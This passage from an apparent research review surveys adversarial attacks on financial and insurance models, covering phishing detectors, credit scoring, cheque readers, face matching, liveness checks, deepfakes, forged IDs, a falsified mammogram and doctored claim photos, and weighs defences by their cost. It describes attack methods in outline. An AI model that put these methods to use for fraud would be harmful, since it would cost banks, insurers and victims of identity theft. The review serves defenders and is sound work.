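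All of this depends on the defender's estimates of what an attack costs. A bank that underestimates the cost ends up with more protection than it needs, while one that overestimates it leaves cheap attacks open. Kireev and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### What attackers have been seen to do

If cheap changes are enough, thieves have little reason to use sophisticated methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for signs that anyone outside research uses them. They searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

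They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages built to steal passwords. The detector runs several image classifiers on screenshots, so it resembles the systems that researchers attack. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these and picked out 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were a restyled company name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). Another 16 left out the company name. All of these tricks take little effort and need no knowledge of the model.

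A second case study describes how Facebook stops spam. Its system checks in turn for automated activity, fake accounts, spammer-like behaviour and forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check blocked them. Researchers mostly attack the kind of model used in the last check, and the earlier checks are there partly to stop an attacker from sending that model thousands of queries.

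The remaining case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to disguise ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors that returned a probability. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners needed about 32 queries per page, well under the hundreds that most published attacks use, because they knew a great deal about how web pages work. But query counts leave out the time an attack takes, and the winning attack was the slowest. The two winners submitted their last entry after 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12.

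Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Deep learning was the only method considered in 89% of the papers, although many banks use tree models. One in five experimented on a real system, and 27% did not mention economics at all. In a 2023 talk, they added that three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars.

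### The case against robust models for most firms

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that most companies should not pay for a robust model yet. They rely on four premises:

- Attackers usually have an easier route. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead.
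- An attacker who knows everything about a model has generally broken into the company already, so a robust model is a second line of defence.
- Robust models are less accurate, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.
- Ordinary system design removes much of the risk. A company can require registration, add hand-written rules, retrain so that old attacks expire, and audit randomly chosen decisions.

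They put the trade-off into a formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of decisions that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on ordinary inputs. Leaving training costs aside, the two models cost the same when

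z = c_a · p · A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a · p)

If the two kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

The result changes quickly when a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. The table applies the formula to a model with 95% accuracy and gives the most accuracy, in percentage points, that a robust model could lose and still be worthwhile.

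| Share of decisions that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that will not return it. They exempt governments, banks and other financial institutions from their advice because these face continuous attacks and the rewards are high. Their argument therefore supports ignoring adversarial examples at a small retailer but not at a card issuer.

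The formula also makes robust models look better than they are. The best CIFAR-10 model on the main public leaderboard still fails on a quarter of attacked pictures, and adversarial training ruined two of the five loan networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested. Some of the advice on system design is optimistic too, since retraining the bank's model may do little to hinder an attacker with old data.

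*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to network intrusion detection and describes most defences against gradient attacks as expensive and of little benefit.

### Attacks that leave no record

The phishing study examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that the detector confidently passed. Strong adversarial examples tend to produce confident mistakes, as when GoogLeNet classified the panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain how the pages were made without asking the attackers, and the talk ends with the concession that nobody can yet prove the claim in the title.

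Payment, credit and insurance records each leave out different information about an attack. A cardholder usually complains about a payment they did not make, so the bank learns of the fraud but not how the thief chose the amount. When a borrower gets a loan with a carefully altered application and then defaults, the default looks the same as one caused by bad luck. If an insurer pays an exaggerated claim, there may be no sign of the fraud, since the customer has no reason to complain.

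Random audits help somewhat. If auditors examine 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of all decisions. According to the table, that limit is too weak to rule out the need for a robust model if an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error. It also assumes that the auditors recognise any attack they examine.

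The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper also focuses narrowly on whether attackers compute gradients, but attackers can search systematically without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could replace the gradient step with random trials and keep the best result. Square Attack and FRAUD-RLA already work without the target's gradient, and a thief who used either would leave only a series of payments as evidence.

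The cost of an attack also falls over time. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote, said that the expense for a criminal lies in building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable mark, rather than in computing an adversarial example. The tool has to be built only once, and software that helps to write software makes it cheaper to build. The team that used 9,982 queries in the phishing contest probably automated them with little human effort, and card criminals already run tests by the million. Past behaviour is therefore good evidence about which threats a bank should deal with first, but weaker evidence about what criminals will do once the tools are cheap.

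### Borrowers who change what they do

A loan applicant may respond to a scoring model without attacking it in the usual sense. If a lender rewards low card balances, applicants will pay down their cards just before applying. Economists and computer scientists study such responses under the name strategic classification. Kireev and colleagues note that researchers in this field do not treat people who respond this way as adversaries, and usually set the gain at +1 for a favourable decision and −1 for an unfavourable one.

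Gaming differs from an adversarial example in several ways. The record is usually true, because the applicant really did pay down the card, so checking documents does not expose the gaming. The applicant needs only a rumour about what the lender rewards, not a copy of the model. Many people may act on the same rumour and change the whole population the model scores, whereas an adversarial example changes one record. Gaming can also change the correct label, as a real rise in income does, if the borrower pays off the debts for good.

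Credit piggybacking lies between gaming and fraud. A person with a poor credit score pays someone with a good one to share a credit account. Kireev and colleagues modelled each such deal as moving the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1:

x′ = (x + 1) / 2

If each deal halves the gap between a credit score and its maximum of 1, going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. If each deal costs C, moving from x to x′ costs C · log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)). At an illustrative price of $10,000 per deal, raising a score from 0.5 to 0.9 costs about $23,200, which makes sense for buying a house but not a phone. The formula was devised without knowing how credit bureaus calculate scores, so it shows only how the price can rise steeply as a score approaches its limit.

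Evidence on how real people respond is harder to get, because a lender sees how people behave under its own rule but not how they would behave under another. To measure this, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), in which an app rewarded people according to how they used their phones. They estimated what it cost people to change each kind of behavior and built those costs into the decision rule. When people had a reason to game the rules, this one did better than one from standard machine learning.

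This kind of rule gives less weight to behavior that people can easily change, and it can work even when they know the rule.

### What a defence takes from honest customers

The simplest defence is to ignore every field an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues tested this by blanking out those fields in training and use. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A detector of automated Twitter accounts lost only 0.2 points. A more elaborate defence is worth having only if it beats this one, and adversarial training against a $30 budget did not beat it on IEEE-CIS.

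Two recent credit studies report that adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary applications little or not at all, whereas robust models in image research lose several points. Both credit results should be interpreted cautiously.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network that predicts loan defaults, using projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.05 standard deviations. The attack lowered the model's ROC AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. ROC AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing. Adversarial training raised the score to 0.743 without an attack and 0.666 with one, recovering only about a ninth of the loss. It improved calibration more, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual default rates under attack from 0.081 to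 about 0.03.

Baviskar also reports that the attack raised the portfolio's expected loss by 5%. Expected loss multiplies each loan's probability of default by its size and the share the lender would lose. If that probability is the model's own prediction, as it appears to be, the 5% rise means that the model predicted more defaults, not that the lender lost more money. A cheating applicant would try to lower the predicted probability of default. The study has a single author, tests one network, gives the attacker full access to it, and does not name its dataset, so its results are weak evidence about real lenders.

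*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (September 2026) is a larger study, from the University of Twente. It used nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and three kinds of model, and let the attacker change only fields such as income, debts, loan purpose and postcode. Four kinds of attack lowered ROC AUC from 0.903–0.906 to 0.855–0.878. Of about 62,600 applications, the logistic regression marked about 17,200 as likely defaults without an attack and 15,900 under FGSM.

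After adversarial training, the models scored 0.947 to 0.980 on the gradient attacks they had trained on, which was higher than their earlier scores on honest applications. A real attack should not make defaulters easier to find. The most likely explanation is that the attack leaves a recognisable mark on the records it alters, and the models learned to detect it. Mądry and colleagues saw networks learn the patterns FGSM produces in the same way. An applicant who lied by hand would not leave that mark, and the training carried over poorly to random corruption of the fields.

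Two other details make the results hard to apply. The undefended models did far better than Zeng and colleagues' network on Lending Club loans, which suggests that some field in this version of the data reveals the outcome. The attack could change each field by up to a tenth of its range. The highest income in the raw data was $8.7 million, so unless the researchers' filters removed such cases, an applicant could have added hundreds of thousands of dollars to their stated income.

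The study is more informative about the customers a lender turns away. With no attack and no defence, the neural network marked about 17,700 applicants as likely defaulters, but 47% of them had repaid. That is about 8,200 good borrowers, or 16% of all those who repaid. For each percentage point that a defence added to that 16%, a lender would refuse about 500 more good borrowers in a group this size, and they would not learn that a defence against someone else was the reason.

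In payments, the same drawback appears as more false alarms. Paladini and colleagues' defence against poisoning raised them by 13% to 83%. Suppose a detector wrongly stops 1% of genuine payments, as Melo and colleagues' did, and a defence raises that rate by the same proportions. In a million payments, of which 1,700 are fraudulent, it would stop an extra 1,300 to 8,300 genuine ones. If each false alarm costs the bank $5 and each fraud $125, the defence has to prevent between 52 and 331 extra frauds to break even, or 3% to 19% of all the frauds. If one in 50 wrongly stopped customers takes $500 of business elsewhere, each false alarm costs $15 and the defence has to prevent three times as many frauds.

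## Images inside payments, credit and insurance

Some models in finance score images rather than rows of fields. A customer may photograph a cheque to pay it in, show a phone camera their passport and then their face to open an account, or send an insurer pictures of a damaged car. The rules that made many altered loan and payment records impossible do not apply to pictures, so protection has to come from controlling how the picture reaches the model and from the other checks around it.

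*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, separates two ways of getting a false picture into a system. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows a false object to a genuine camera, while in an injection attack they bypass the camera and supply a file. The difference also matters for small perturbations. Photographing a fine pattern blurs it and changes its lighting, as the tests with printed road signs showed, but an injected file can reach the model almost exactly as the attacker made it.

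### Cheques paid in by phone

A bank's software converts the photograph of a cheque to pure black and white, then one model reads the amount in figures and another reads it in words. The system flags the cheque if the two amounts differ or either model has low confidence, so an attack has to make both models read the same wrong amount.

Black-and-white images also rule out the faint shading that image attacks usually add, because the attacker can only flip a pixel from one colour to the other. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack for such images. It flips pixels only at the edges of pen strokes, where a stray dot is hard to see, and picks the ones that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct reading. On a cheque, it first lowers both models' confidence in the true amount, then pushes both towards a wrong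 amount that each already scores as fairly likely.

The researchers licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one case, both models read a cheque for $401 as $701 with at least 80% confidence. Where both models were at least 50% confident in the wrong amount, the attack had flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide.

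In the same study, a single text reader was much easier to fool. Flipping one pixel made Tesseract, a widely used open-source reader, mistake about half of 100 printed words for different English words. The systems also differ in other ways, but the second reader probably accounts for much of the gap.

Those high-confidence successes took about 10,400 queries each on average, and the software returned confidence scores for every query. Nobody could make that many trial deposits through a bank's app. But an attacker with a licensed copy of the software could test in private and deposit only the cheques that had already worked. The 17.1% would then be the share of usable cheques, and almost every deposit could succeed if the bank ran the same software with the same settings. Balkanski and colleagues note that access to such software is limited and that each query is expensive.

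Balkanski and colleagues altered image files, not paper cheques. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) had found that slightly transforming a picture made most simple adversarial examples harmless, and concluded that such examples are not a problem for reading digits on cheques. It made an exception for people who can send the model a file directly, for instance to change the amount paid into their own account. Balkanski and colleagues argue that phone deposits fall under this exception, because a fraudster can replace the camera's picture with a file. The attack therefore depends on the bank's app failing to notice the substitution.

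Even then, the person who wrote the cheque for $401 sees $701 leave their account and has reason to complain. The money is in an account the bank opened for a named customer, but the name is little help if the customer's identity was false.

### Faces compared by a model

When someone opens an account remotely, the phone typically captures an identity document, reads its chip if it has one, and takes a selfie to compare with the portrait, as *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes. To compare two faces a and b, a network turns each into a list of numbers, f(a) and f(b), and the system accepts them as the same person if their similarity is above a threshold τ:

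f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖) > τ

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes impersonation, which raises the attacker's similarity to a chosen victim, from obfuscation, which lowers the attacker's similarity to their own stored face. A fraudster opening an account in somebody else's name would use impersonation.

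Researchers have fooled commercial face-matching services without access to the underlying models. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018) reports success rates against three services of 69% to 85% for impersonation and 95% to 98% for avoiding recognition. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) describes a successful attack on a Tencent service, though on only ten pairs of faces.

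*Face-Off* (2020) describes altered faces that fooled three commercial services, none of which added a defence over two years. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary faces by 11.9 percentage points in one test, which may explain why. In 2026, portraits altered by *Flux-Guard*, a privacy tool, still had high average similarity scores with a chosen other person on the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun. These averages do not show what share of the faces would pass a bank's threshold.

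These tests cover only matching. A bank's selfie check usually adds a liveness test, which looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) covers both matching and liveness. For each of 50 pairs of attacker and victim, the researchers computed the shape and colors of a patch, 3D-printed it, and stuck it to the attacker's face.

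| Target | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Three face-matching services (average similarity) | 22%, 9%, 24% | 82%, 84%, 75% |
| Four anti-spoofing services | not tested | 46, 48, 41 and 48 of 50 passed |
| Four complete devices, including two phones | not tested | 23 of 50, 6 of 10, 7 of 10 and 3 of 10 passed |

Complete devices accepted 39 of 80 attempts, a much lower rate than that of the anti-spoofing services alone, presumably because an attacker has to pass both matching and anti-spoofing at once. The patch also makes a large change to a small area of the face, so a clerk in a branch would probably notice it, but a remote check may have no clerk.

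### Synthetic faces

A deepfake replaces the whole face, so the changes to the image don't have to be small. In *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li, Wang and colleagues made fake pictures and videos from a single photograph of each victim and sent them to six commercial liveness services. The services offered up to four kinds of check: a still picture, a silent video, a video of the customer speaking random digits, and a video of requested head movements.

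Five services offered a check based on a silent video. With the best technique for each service, more than 40% of the fake videos passed both liveness detection and face matching at all five, and more than 90% passed at one. Random requests, such as moving the head or speaking digits, helped less than expected. On one service, 80% of the fakes passed the head-movement check. Another service matched lip movements to the spoken digits, which stopped every fake until the researchers recorded source videos with the right lip movements.

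The services also rejected many genuine videos. One accepted only 25% of genuine silent videos, and its deepfake detector passed 37% of real videos but about 60% of those made with one deepfake technique. The genuine videos came from a research dataset, so customers following on-screen instructions would probably be accepted more often. The vendors confirmed the findings and one announced a deepfake detection project, so today's services may differ considerably from those of 2022.

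### Forged documents

The applicant also controls the picture of the identity document. In their survey, Das and colleagues classify attacks as false documents shown to a camera, files injected into the system, or documents made with generative AI. They don't list small perturbations that fool a document checker as a separate class, and the reported crimes involve ordinary forgery.

OnlyFake, a website that sold AI-generated passports and driving licences for roughly $15 each, is the largest case in the survey. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, its operator sold more than 10,000 documents, pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Prosecutors said buyers mainly used the documents to get past identity checks at financial institutions and cryptocurrency exchanges (SC Media, *Man pleads guilty to operating AI fake ID website OnlyFake*).

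Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools* summarises an Indian police case in which two brothers allegedly used the same method against lenders, editing other people's identity documents to take out more than 70 loans worth over 10 million rupees. The lenders did not require physical verification. The case came to light through a victim rather than the lenders' own checks, when he found that loans he had never taken were damaging his credit score.

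Forgery-detection software is a weak defence so far. Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards that the models had not seen in training, and even the strongest accepted more than 25% of the fakes as genuine. Some live services also seem to check documents poorly. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites, found that four of the eight providers that accepted uploaded documents let through deliberately obvious fakes. Banks have stronger legal duties when they open accounts, but the technical task is similar.

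Reading the chip in a passport is a better check, because its data can be verified cryptographically and altering a picture does not affect the result. But many remote checks cannot use the chip, because the document has none or the customer's device cannot read it. European standards now require companies that issue digital certificates to be independently tested on whether they can detect injected biometric data.

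Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly targeted such a company, making 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people with deepfakes and forged documents in live video checks. His face-changing software failed for a moment and exposed his real face, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). He had used 24 devices with more than 320 phone lines, many registered under stolen identities. A bank that compared devices and phone numbers across applications might therefore have found links that no single image would reveal.

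### A falsified mammogram

*Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023) works through an attack on a health insurer that uses a model to classify tumours in mammograms. In the scenario, a claimant with a benign tumour alters the image so that the model classifies the tumour as malignant, which brings a larger payment.

The study used 116 mammograms with abnormalities from a public collection, 64 benign and 52 malignant, and added rotated copies to enlarge the set. The trained network was 97% accurate on test images. The study then attacked it with PGD, the multi-step gradient attack, under different budgets. The second column of the table assumes the usual pixel range of 0 to 1.

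| Largest change to a pixel | In brightness steps out of 255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 92.7% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 69.1% |
| 0.010 | 2.6 | 51.2% |
| 0.015 | 3.8 | 43.1% |

Changing the images by fewer than four brightness steps made the network less accurate than random guessing. A universal attack, which applies one pattern of changes to many images, also made it classify benign tumours as malignant. A person is unlikely to notice changes this small. Larger changes fool the model more often but are easier for a trained person to see.

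The table overstates what a fraudulent claimant gains, because accuracy counts errors in both directions and a malignant tumour misread as benign earns the claimant nothing. The attacker also had full access to the model. The starting accuracy may also be too high. All the published figures correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 123, but there were only 116 originals, so the test pictures probably included rotated copies. If copies of the same mammogram were in both the training and test sets, the network had an easier task than it would have with new patients.

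Patients do not usually control their scans, because clinics make and keep them. Amerirad and colleagues point out that hospitals, doctors and nurses sometimes take part in health-insurance fraud, and such an accomplice could supply an altered file. But a doctor willing to do that could also write a false diagnosis, which requires no knowledge of the insurer's model.

They discuss several remedies:

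- **Adversarial training.** They cite a review that considers it the most effective defence but too computationally demanding to be efficient.
- **Certified defences.** These come with a mathematical guarantee but seldom work on large models.
- **Sensitivity audits.** The insurer varies the inputs and assumptions of a model and checks how much its results change.
- **More medical data.** The insurer compares the image with the rest of the patient's record.
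- **Human oversight.** The insurer balances the model's autonomy with review by staff.

They favour a company-wide view over any single technical fix, starting with sensitivity audits. An audit that varies pictures at random would probably miss their attack, because random changes largely cancel out while an attacker's changes add up. They concede that sensitivity analysis is likely to work best when the attack is less subtle or when other medical data accompany the image. The other data seem the stronger protection, since a real cancer also produces biopsy results, prescriptions and bills, which an attacker cannot create by changing a few pixels.

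### Damage photographs and receipts

A claimant has more control over a photograph of a dented car or a flooded kitchen than over a mammogram, because the claimant takes the picture and may be the only witness. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm note, shows how a generative model can make minor damage in a real photograph look serious. The same tools can produce fake meal receipts.

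Published tests of small perturbations against an insurer's own damage model are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 experiments on commercial multimodal models, in which altered pictures made most of the models describe a scene of the attacker's choice more than half the time. An insurer that used one of these models to describe claim photographs could have the same weakness, although the experiments did not involve claims.

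Aviva (2026), a large British insurer, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, or about £12,700 each. It reports that more claimants, above all in motor insurance, are submitting AI-generated images and doctored paperwork, but it has not published how many. The total includes only the claims that Aviva detected, so it depends on how hard the company looked.

Much of the fraud that Aviva describes does not require a fake image. Fraudsters are moving from staged collisions to exaggerated repair costs, car hire and injuries. Detected home insurance fraud rose by 15% and often involved otherwise genuine claims in which customers overstated the damage or the value of the contents.

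Other insurers share the concern but give no count. Australian insurers admit their defences have not kept pace with doctored photographs and invented paperwork, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026). Hughes (2026) reports in *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud* that Karl Parr, a claims director at Axa, fears AI-assisted claims will make fraud seem normal.

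### Whether a fraudster needs a small perturbation

A small perturbation leaves a picture looking the same to a person, which is a disadvantage for most frauds in this section. If a claimant alters a photograph of an undamaged car until a model reports a wreck, an adjuster who opens the file still sees an undamaged car. A selfie that only a model mistakes for the victim has the same problem if a member of staff looks at it. A generated picture of a wreck may fool both the model and the adjuster. Forgery is also cheap and requires no knowledge of the model, and the attackers behind the phishing pages collected in 2022 showed a similar preference for simple tricks.

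The main advantage of a perturbation to a fraudster is deniability. A generated photograph of a wreck is evidence of a lie, and many property policies allow an insurer to refuse the whole claim if the customer intentionally misrepresented a material fact. A perturbed photograph of real, minor damage still shows that damage, so an overpayment looks like the insurer's mistake. The altered cheque is deniable for the same reason, because anyone who checks it later sees $401. Deniability helps most where a model decides alone and staff look only afterwards. Such a fraud would be unlikely to appear in police reports or insurers' figures.

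Perturbations may also become useful for hiding forgeries. Insurers can buy image classifiers that detect AI-generated pictures. The claimant supplies the file, and could practise on the detector if it is on public sale. Li and colleagues found that deepfakes got past liveness services more easily when the network that made them had been trained against another network that detected fakes. This shows that forgers can optimise against detectors, though the method does not add a small perturbation to a finished picture.

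Even without such attacks, a detector can cause trouble for honest customers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims contain a generated picture, and that a detector catches 75 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine claims. It would flag 570 claims, of which only 75, or 13%, are fraudulent. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, already worries that people are dismissing genuine footage as AI (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*).

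Debevoise recommends several checks that do not rely on a detector. An insurer can ask for photographs from several angles with an object of known size in view, request the original files, visit the site, or hold a live video call in which an adjuster tells the customer where to point the camera. A live call makes it harder to use a file prepared in advance, whether forged or perturbed, but it takes an adjuster's time on every claim, and most claims are honest.
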